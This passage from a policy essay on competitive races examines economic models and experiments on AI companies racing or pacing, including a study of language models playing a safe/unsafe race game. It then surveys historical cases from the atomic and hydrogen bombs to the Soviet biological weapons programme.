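Between 18% and 33%, the companies may end up racing or pacing. Both would prefer to pace, and they can keep pacing if each expects the other to race after any breach. But a company that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. The obstacle to pacing is distrust, as in the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model.

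Pacing requires the leader to give up its lead by waiting while the company behind races to catch up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader gains from waiting if both companies will pace afterwards. But if the rival will keep racing, waiting lowers the leader's expected profit by about 1.5%, so it doesn't wait. An agreement to pace can also come too late. A leader already far above the threshold may refuse to wait because it would have to forgo growth for a long time and would be in danger throughout.

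"Low risk" in this model can be very high by ordinary standards. In the example, a 15% yearly chance of disaster counts as low, although it adds up to about 80% over ten years. If the companies race forever, disaster is certain eventually. They accept this because they discount the distant future and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society.

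Faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier, because a company gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed, the limits in the example would fall from 18% and 33% to about 10% and 18%.

The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to US-China competition. Governments may care more than companies about being ahead. If a rival's progress hurts a state almost as much as its own progress helps, it gains almost nothing when both race, and the lower limit falls towards zero. Bitter rivals would then have more to gain from pacing together, whereas in the 2013 model enmity only makes teams less careful. Bitter rivals could still end up racing, because the upper limit would not change.

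### The effect of hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each company can see the other's capabilities. In practice, AI companies develop systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between development and release, during which the rival cannot see the new capability. A company that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unseen for the whole delay. The rival may start racing once it finds out, but the company that cheated keeps the lead it has built.

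The table applies their formula to the same example, with a discount rate of 50% a year. The rate is this high because, in the model, it must exceed the 40% growth of two racing companies.

| Yearly chance of disaster above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 18% | Pacing cannot last at any delay |
| 20% | 4 months |
| 26% | 2 years |
| Above 33% | Any delay |

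Companies need to know less about each other to keep pacing themselves when the danger is greater. When the danger barely justifies pacing, a few months of secrecy are enough to end it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

The calculation assumes that a system cannot cause a disaster before its release. This is doubtful for AI, since a company may use a new system extensively in its own work before releasing it. If unreleased systems are also dangerous, a side that cheats faces the risk sooner. This should deter cheating somewhat, but if one side cheats anyway, its rival is in danger without knowing it.

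### The prize and the shared hazard

Competitors may hurry because they want the prize or because they bear only part of the danger they create. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, tries to separate these causes. In the paper, three AI companies compete during a takeoff period. The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three stand to gain.

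When the companies race, the takeoff takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Both numbers are inputs rather than estimates, and Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that they would choose this. The results therefore show how much would change under other rules if the scenario were right, but not how fast companies will race or how dangerous it will be.

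The main alternative is a common rule that binds all three companies to the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. It would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%.

In the model, delay helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of this research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

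The reason that the companies do not choose this pace for themselves can be worked out in four steps:

1. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a company because it receives its payoff sooner.
2. Finishing a month earlier than its rivals is worth another 2.5% because it improves the company's odds of winning the prize. The total gain is 2.75%.
3. If one company delays by a month, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by delaying together. The company therefore delays only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points.
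4. A common rule delays everybody together, so nobody's odds of winning change. It is worth adding another month as long as this cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 points.

Gan removes the causes one at a time to see how much each matters. In one case, the prize no longer depends on speed. In the other, the prize remains, but each company counts the full hazard that its research adds, as if its own haste were three times as dangerous to it. The 37 months in the table come from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

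| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Full hazard counted, prize for speed remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. But if the companies already count the full hazard, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the prize and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects: a company that ignores two thirds of the danger reacts three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap. If the scenario starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes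 the larger cause. If the starting chance is below about 12%, no strength of competition would make the companies race at the assumed speed.

The common rule is also extreme, because it nearly stops capability research for more than five years. A rule that capped the delay at 12 months would lower the risk only to 47%.

### When only one company holds back

If only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. The other two companies still produce most of the danger.

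When all the companies start level and one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps in any case, and speed up if it is small. With only two competitors, Gan's condition for slowing down is always met, because a rival that is already likely to win gains less from another month's lead. This is mildly encouraging for a contest between two countries, although it applies only when they start level and the slowdown is small.

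Requiring more safety research does not remove the incentive to hurry. If all three companies must devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they race faster, and the risk falls only to about 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same share would reduce the risk to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to leave the race as fast as before.

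If all three companies published every finding immediately, they would slow to the common rule's pace. None could get ahead, and each company's research would advance all three and so carry the full hazard. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out. Publishing would also inform foreign competitors, whom the model omits, so the result would do little to reassure a government worried about China.

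The companies in this model set their research share once and keep it, so the model may understate what one company could achieve by holding back on the condition that others follow.

### People in a repeated race

The Anh Han, first author on the 2019 model, later helped test a version of its game on people. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They paired the players and asked each to act for a company in a technological race.

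In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player earns 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

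The winner may then suffer a setback and lose all its points from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows how often people played Unsafe from the second round on. It also shows the expected earnings, calculated from the rules, of two players who both stick to one choice over a game of average length.

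| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices | Points each if both always play Safe | Points each if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, people still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always choose Unsafe lose almost everything they could have had by playing Safe.

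However, the game does not test a shared hazard. Only the winner or tied players can suffer the setback, no matter how recklessly the loser played, and one player's setback does not hurt the other. In Grace's comparison, the ice would break only under the first person to reach the far shore. The experiment can show whether people sacrifice safety for speed when they may suffer the setback themselves, but not whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that harms everyone.

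Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. People played Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later. That group played Unsafe more often, but the difference was small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation) and was no longer statistically significant in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

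The effects they emphasize come from exploratory analyses, which they chose after seeing these results. The clearest effect is imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the round after an opponent had played it, depending on the regression. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to play it later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) when the regression omits a player's opening choice. After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because playing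 Unsafe puts a player ahead. The study is therefore better evidence that people respond to an opponent's unsafe play with their own than that falling behind makes them reckless.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They recorded 60 plays by each model and compared them with the human data. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

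Human players varied widely, while most of the models kept to a few patterns of play. Some models also responded to risk far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, played Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. People tended to copy their opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of what they did next. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5, but the opponent's last move barely predicted what GPT-5-nano did.

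It is uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Telling a model that it represented a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The rates therefore describe particular models under particular instructions, and are weak evidence of how governments or companies would behave.

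Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of a model. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, whereas several of the formal models predict a steady rise in danger with more competitors. But adding players also changed the earnings in each round and the length of the instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having more rivals.

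## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939 to 1954

During the Second World War, scientists in the United States and Britain believed they were racing Nazi Germany to build the atomic bomb. The American-led effort, the Manhattan Project, is the strongest historical case for racing, and the congressional commission that wanted a crash programme for AGI took it as a model.

### The race with Germany

Germany appeared to have a head start. In 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. As Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts, nuclear physicists saw almost at once that in a large enough lump of the right kind of uranium, each split could trigger more, releasing an enormous amount of energy in an instant. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest physicists alive, and had taken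 over uranium mines in Czechoslovakia.

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, alerting President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. No laboratory experiment had then shown that fission could proceed under the conditions of an explosion, according to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007). The letters Einstein signed mentioned Carl von Weizsäcker, a nuclear astrophysicist with close ties to the German government, who would know that a bomb was possible. This was good evidence that Germany could start a bomb project, but it did not show how far Germany had got.

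A German monopoly on the atomic bomb looked close to the worst possible outcome. Hitler's government was conquering Europe, and if it alone had the bomb, it could have destroyed cities without fear of nuclear retaliation. Miller (2005), in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, quotes Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project from Britain. Rotblat convinced himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only if they had one too and threatened to retaliate. He never meant them to use it. His argument only requires the Allies to get a bomb soon after Germany, because they could threaten to retaliate without being first. But they did not know how close Germany was to a bomb, so the only way to be sure of not falling far behind was to go as fast as they could.

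Given what the Allies knew, racing to build the atomic bomb was defensible. If they held back while Germany was building one, they might lose the war, whereas racing against a German program that did not exist would waste a great deal of money. They did not yet have any particular reason to fear an accident that would reach beyond the laboratory.

Germany dropped out of the race early. In 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues presented the idea of a uranium bomb to the German leadership, but the scientists doubted that they could deliver one in time to affect the war. Germany put its money and effort into the V-2 rocket instead, though small-scale reactor research continued. The US Army took over the American project that same year and began to expand it enormously, so most of the Allied effort came after Germany had already given up on building a bomb.

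They learned this from a mission code-named Alsos, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its members found papers belonging to Weizsäcker, the man in Einstein's letters. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

### After the rival dropped out

Rotblat had begun to doubt the German threat before then. He reasoned that if the Americans, with all their resources, were taking so long, Germany was unlikely to build a bomb first. But he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, that he kept working because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany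 had abandoned its project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons other scientists gave Rotblat for staying on the project. Most often, they were curious whether the theory was right and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

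Rotblat was writing forty years later and was arguing for a position, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, gave a similar account. *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes him as saying that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He did not think anybody had opposed making the bomb.

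From late 1944 the Manhattan Project had no close rival, but it went on as fast as before. Japan had no prospect of building a bomb before the war ended, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. People were dying every day in the war with Japan, which was a serious reason to hurry but not a reason to race.

Secrecy made it harder for anyone to reconsider. Players in a formal model change course as soon as their payoffs change, but only one scientist at Los Alamos, Rotblat, did so. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Their chief admitted the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

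### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to discuss the theory of the bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In fusion, light nuclei join and release energy. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, name Teller as the person who raised and spread the fear that a bomb might also start fusion in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

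Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* transcribes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what happened next. Oppenheimer called the idea "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. (Nautilus dates the visit to Compton to July 1943, but 1942 fits the Berkeley meeting better.) Teller later asked Emil Konopinski, who had also been at Berkeley, to do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

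The best-known version of that calculation is LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose it, because the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes.

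When the three physicists were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that every fusion releases as much energy as the most productive reaction they feared. They still calculated that more energy would be lost than gained at every temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 forum post that works through the report, puts the smallest ratio of loss to gain at 1.6.

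The ratio of 1.6 applies at roughly 100 billion degrees, while the air around an atomic bomb of the time reached about 1 million, so the margin was larger than the ratio suggests. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because fast particles would carry the energy out of a smaller one. By the forum post's estimate, the first bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million. Hot electrons also pass energy to any light they collide with, which widens the margin further.

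Bethe (1946) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air or the oceans. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 times hotter than the air around an atomic bomb, and stars contain the same elements as air and water. Even there, the likeliest reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. Bethe treated this as supporting evidence only, because the temperature inside a star is a theoretical estimate. He relied mainly on quantum theory, which experiments had confirmed for collisions between light nuclei. The particles around a bomb have less energy than those physicists normally used in the laboratory. Bethe trusted the theory at these lower energies, though he expected new phenomena at energies above the laboratory range. He still called for a new calculation before the test of any improved bomb.

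Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended less confidently, leaving open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way and calling further work "highly desirable". Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, had written to Bethe that March about the danger of an underwater test. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but found the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak".

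The story that the scientists knowingly risked destroying the planet comes mostly from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, which is quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. According to Buck, Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, and Horgan's article misstates it as one in three million.

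Bethe replied to Dudley, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He said that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and in the 1991 interview he added that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The 1946 report doesn't support the figure either. Its result is a ratio of energies, and getting a probability from it would require estimating the chance that the physics or the arithmetic was wrong. Time reported that Bethe was once less absolute, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

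If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was remarkably strict. Buck quotes him as preferring Nazi slavery to a chance of ending mankind. The break-even test used invented odds in which racing lifts a side's chance of winning from 40% to 70%. Under those odds, and if going carefully carries no risk of disaster, an official who refuses any risk above three in a million has an enmity of about 0.00001, meaning he considers a victory for Hitler one hundred-thousandth as bad as the end of the world. Someone who counted all future generations might well agree. Officials with that attitude would never accept the double-digit risks that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about.

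German leaders heard a similar worry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stay under control and got no clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the Earth might become a glowing star. According to Nautilus, this was not why Germany gave up on the bomb.

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a 2026 comment about an AI race with China that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere and ran its test anyway. The forum post about his comment objects that the scientists had answered the question before the test. Bethe's recollections support this. He said his only worry at the test, code-named Trinity, was that a component he had helped design would fail, and that Enrico Fermi's offer of bets on whether the air would burn was a joke to relieve the tension. Teller was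 a little less sure. He wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions about the first test had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

The physicists kept working on the bomb while they estimated the risk. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer felt that the German threat left them no other option. About three years passed between Teller's question and the Trinity test in July 1945, so checking the danger did not delay the bomb. The episode is good evidence that the scientists were careful when care caused no delay, but we can't infer much from it about what they would have done if the answer had required another year.

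### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The accidents that did kill bomb builders happened because they worked with plutonium by hand. A lump of plutonium becomes critical, meaning its chain reaction sustains itself, when enough of the neutrons it gives off stay inside it or bounce back. Scientists tested how close a bomb core was to this point by surrounding it, a little at a time, with material that reflects neutrons while they watched their radiation counters.

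On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram core, with only a guard present. The counters showed that one more brick would make the core supercritical. As he pulled the brick back, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the pile. He took the pile apart by hand and died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

The laboratory then required at least two people and two neutron counters with audible alarms for such experiments. Despite these rules, Louis Slotin had an accident on 21 May 1946 while showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the core. Spacers should have kept a gap open, but he had removed them and was holding up one edge with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the half-sphere dropped shut. Slotin threw it off, but he had already received a fatal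 dose, and he died nine days later. Seven other people were in the room. Los Alamos then ended hands-on experiments of this kind and used remote-controlled equipment, with the operators about a quarter of a mile away.

Both accidents happened after Germany's surrender, and Slotin's came some nine months after Japan's, so they are hard to blame directly on the race. The wartime rush had shaped the laboratory's habits, though, and these persisted after the rush ended. Slotin's accident probably owed more to familiarity, since he had done the experiment many times. Both accidents harmed only people in the room and put no one outside the laboratory in danger.

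### Castle Bravo

During the war Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing", but he worked on it because he assumed German scientists would have had the same idea. After the Soviet Union tested its atomic bomb in 1949, Teller warned that the United States might fall behind in thermonuclear weapons, which get much of their energy from fusion. Oppenheimer opposed the new bomb because he thought it would only bring on an arms race. President Truman sided with Teller in January 1950.

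The first full American hydrogen device, which destroyed a Pacific island in November 1952, used liquid deuterium and needed too much refrigeration to be useful as a weapon. The United States then tested a dry fuel, lithium deuteride, which would fit into a bomb that an aircraft could carry. The test, Castle Bravo, took place on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* gives the expected yield as 4 to 6 megatons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) gives the actual yield as 15 megatons, more than two and a half times what the scientists had expected.

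The designers misjudged lithium-7, the more common of lithium's two natural forms. They were counting on the other form, lithium-6, which produces helium and tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses with deuterium much more readily than deuterium fuses with itself. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) records that Konopinski had pointed out its value at the Berkeley meeting. The designers enriched the fuel to about 40% lithium-6 and treated the remaining lithium-7 as practically inert. But a fast enough neutron also breaks up lithium-7, producing helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb made far more tritium than planned. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel, and that fission produced most of the fallout.

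In LA-602, Konopinski and his colleagues had assumed that every doubtful reaction would happen, whereas the designers of Bravo assumed that one would not. Both groups worked in the same laboratory tradition, but a pessimistic assumption does little harm in a study of whether the world might end, while a weapon designer wants the best estimate of what the device will do. The Bravo designers' estimate was wrong, and the test plan left too little room for error.

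The fallout contaminated an area extending more than 300 miles downwind. The United States evacuated over 230 people from the atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik, including 28 U.S. military personnel, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. Rongelap became uninhabitable. Some counts put the number of islanders who received too much radiation as high as 665. Fallout also covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban nuclear tests.

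The thermonuclear race explains why the United States was testing such large weapons, but it explains the date less well. The Americans were already preparing the Castle tests when the Soviet Union tested a smaller device with lithium deuteride in August 1953, though the Soviet test made them more anxious for a usable bomb. They chose the site mainly because it was far from the American mainland. It was on islands that the United States administered as a United Nations trust territory. The Americans had moved the people of Rongelap away in 1946 before testing bombs of about 20 kilotons at Bikini, but they did not move them in 1954, when they expected a yield of as much as 6 megatons. The wind forecast worsened the night before the 1954 test, but the commanders went ahead.

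A slower programme might have measured how lithium-7 behaves under fast neutrons, or tried a smaller device first, though it could also have made the same mistake. The race is a weaker excuse for the decisions about the wind and the islanders, because waiting a few days for better weather, or evacuating Rongelap beforehand, would have made no difference to the contest with the Soviet Union. The programme and its tight schedule existed because of the rivalry, but the people in charge kept to the schedule even where the rivalry did not require it.

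### How much risk was the bomb worth?

Under the break-even test, the Allies had a strong case for racing in 1942. Suppose that their enmity towards Nazi Germany was 0.9, that going carefully carried no risk of a shared disaster, and that racing would raise their chance of coming first from 50% to 90%. The break-even risk is then about 40%. By the end of 1944, the Allies knew that Germany had almost no chance of building a bomb, so racing could do little more to keep one from Hitler. If it raised their chance of coming first only from 99% to 100%, the break-even risk was below 1%, even though their enmity was unchanged.

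The known accident risks were low enough that the project could arguably pass even the stricter test. Igniting the atmosphere was not a real danger, and the criticality accidents harmed only people in the room. The greatest harm from continuing after 1944 came from deliberate acts: the United States dropped the bomb on two Japanese cities, and the Soviet Union hurried to build its own. Niels Bohr had told Rotblat at Los Alamos that he expected an arms race between East and West. Finishing first gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

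Most of Castle Bravo's victims were islanders and fishermen who belonged to neither side, so the accident is a poor example of a danger the competitors share. A government has less reason to be careful when it can shift the harm to outsiders than when it expects to suffer the harm itself. The models that count only the competitors' losses therefore understate this kind of danger.

The comparison with AI is weakest for the risk the bomb builders handled best, that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They could list the nuclear reactions that might do this, put an upper limit on each, and check their answer against what was known about stars. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable system will do, and are extrapolating from the less capable systems they have tested. A nuclear explosion also stops when its fuel runs out or blows apart. The argument against racing to AGI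 depends on failures that spread, and physicists had ruled out the one bomb failure that could have spread around the world.

The Allies also learned that the Manhattan Project's reason for racing had gone, from Weizsäcker's papers, which they were able to read because their armies had captured Strasbourg. The United States and China cannot check on each other's AI programmes this way.

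## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to sicken people, animals or crops. Over the next few years the Soviet Union began building the largest biological weapons programme any country has ever had. The programme's best-known accident, in 1979, killed more than 60 Soviet citizens and no Americans.

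The Soviet programme learned early that germs endanger the people who handle them. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of a military institute near Moscow, infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He did not know he was ill and travelled to Moscow to report on his progress. He infected two other people there, and all three died. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that local health authorities stopped the outbreak. The government then moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres from the capital.

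### Why the United States stopped

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A contagious disease could spread from the enemy to the attacker's troops and allies, and eventually to its cities. A six-month review by the National Security Council had concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage.

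American planners may also have feared that hostile poor countries would copy them and acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. Secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, so on this account Nixon was deliberately misleading other governments when he implied that they were not worth having. This is compatible with the policy review's finding, because such a weapon may add little to a nuclear arsenal and still be very attractive to a state without one. Nixon was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and renouncing germ weapons was an easy way to answer some of it.

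Nixon signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Soviet Union also signed. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins except for protective or other peaceful purposes, and it bans the equipment for delivering them as weapons. But it includes no means of verification. The exception for protective work makes cheating even harder to prove, because a laboratory that tests an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax.

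### Biopreparat

In the late 1960s the Soviet programme was doing badly. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it, claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

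Zilinskas credits two men with reviving the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted money to catch up with Western work on genetic engineering. In a possibly apocryphal quotation, he said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme, wanted to save it. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the government decided to make the programme far larger. A secret 1971 edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of civilian institutes that worked on weapons.

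Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and harder to treat. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a 2012 book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, describes one project to hide a virus inside a bacterium, so that the antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus. Alibek, a former deputy chief of the programme, writes in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* of "lethal formulations" that took years to discover.

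Soviet designers got some help from the many documents that the United States declassified in the 1970s from its abandoned programme. A Soviet bomblet for spreading germs closely resembled an American one described in them. The US government moved to reclassify many of the documents in 2001, decades too late. Publishing a weapon's details is therefore a poor way for a country to prove that it has given the weapon up.

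### Whether Soviet officials believed the Americans had stopped

Soviet leaders had ordered preparations for chemical and biological warfare in August 1967, after reviewing evidence of a large American programme, which was real. After Nixon's announcement, the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists. In August 1972 it also let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, tour former weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial. A visitor can confirm that one building is no longer used for weapons work, but not that no other building is. Promises about AI are hard to verify for the same reason.

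All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the American programme was continuing and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism.

What the leaders believed is less clear. Zilinskas argues that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, since they saw the raw reports, but may not have passed it on. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win money for their projects. By contrast, *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), a post on a history blog, says the Soviets were completely convinced that the Americans were cheating, because they would have cheated in the Americans' place.

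The United States encouraged the mistake. In the late 1960s the Army and the FBI fed Soviet intelligence false information implying that the United States had a secret biological programme. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who was secretly working for the Americans. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff (2000) asks whether the deceivers were "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake".

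The deception probably strengthened an existing suspicion. It also weakens Zilinskas's argument about the heads of intelligence, because the Americans had invented some of the raw reports they saw. But Ovchinnikov wanted money and Smirnov wanted to keep his programme, whatever the Americans were doing. The leadership had also made the main decision by 1971, although it stepped up the work again in January 1973, at about the time it was receiving disinformation. The Soviet documents on these decisions are still secret, and none of the scientists interviewed was senior enough to have seen them.

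### The leak

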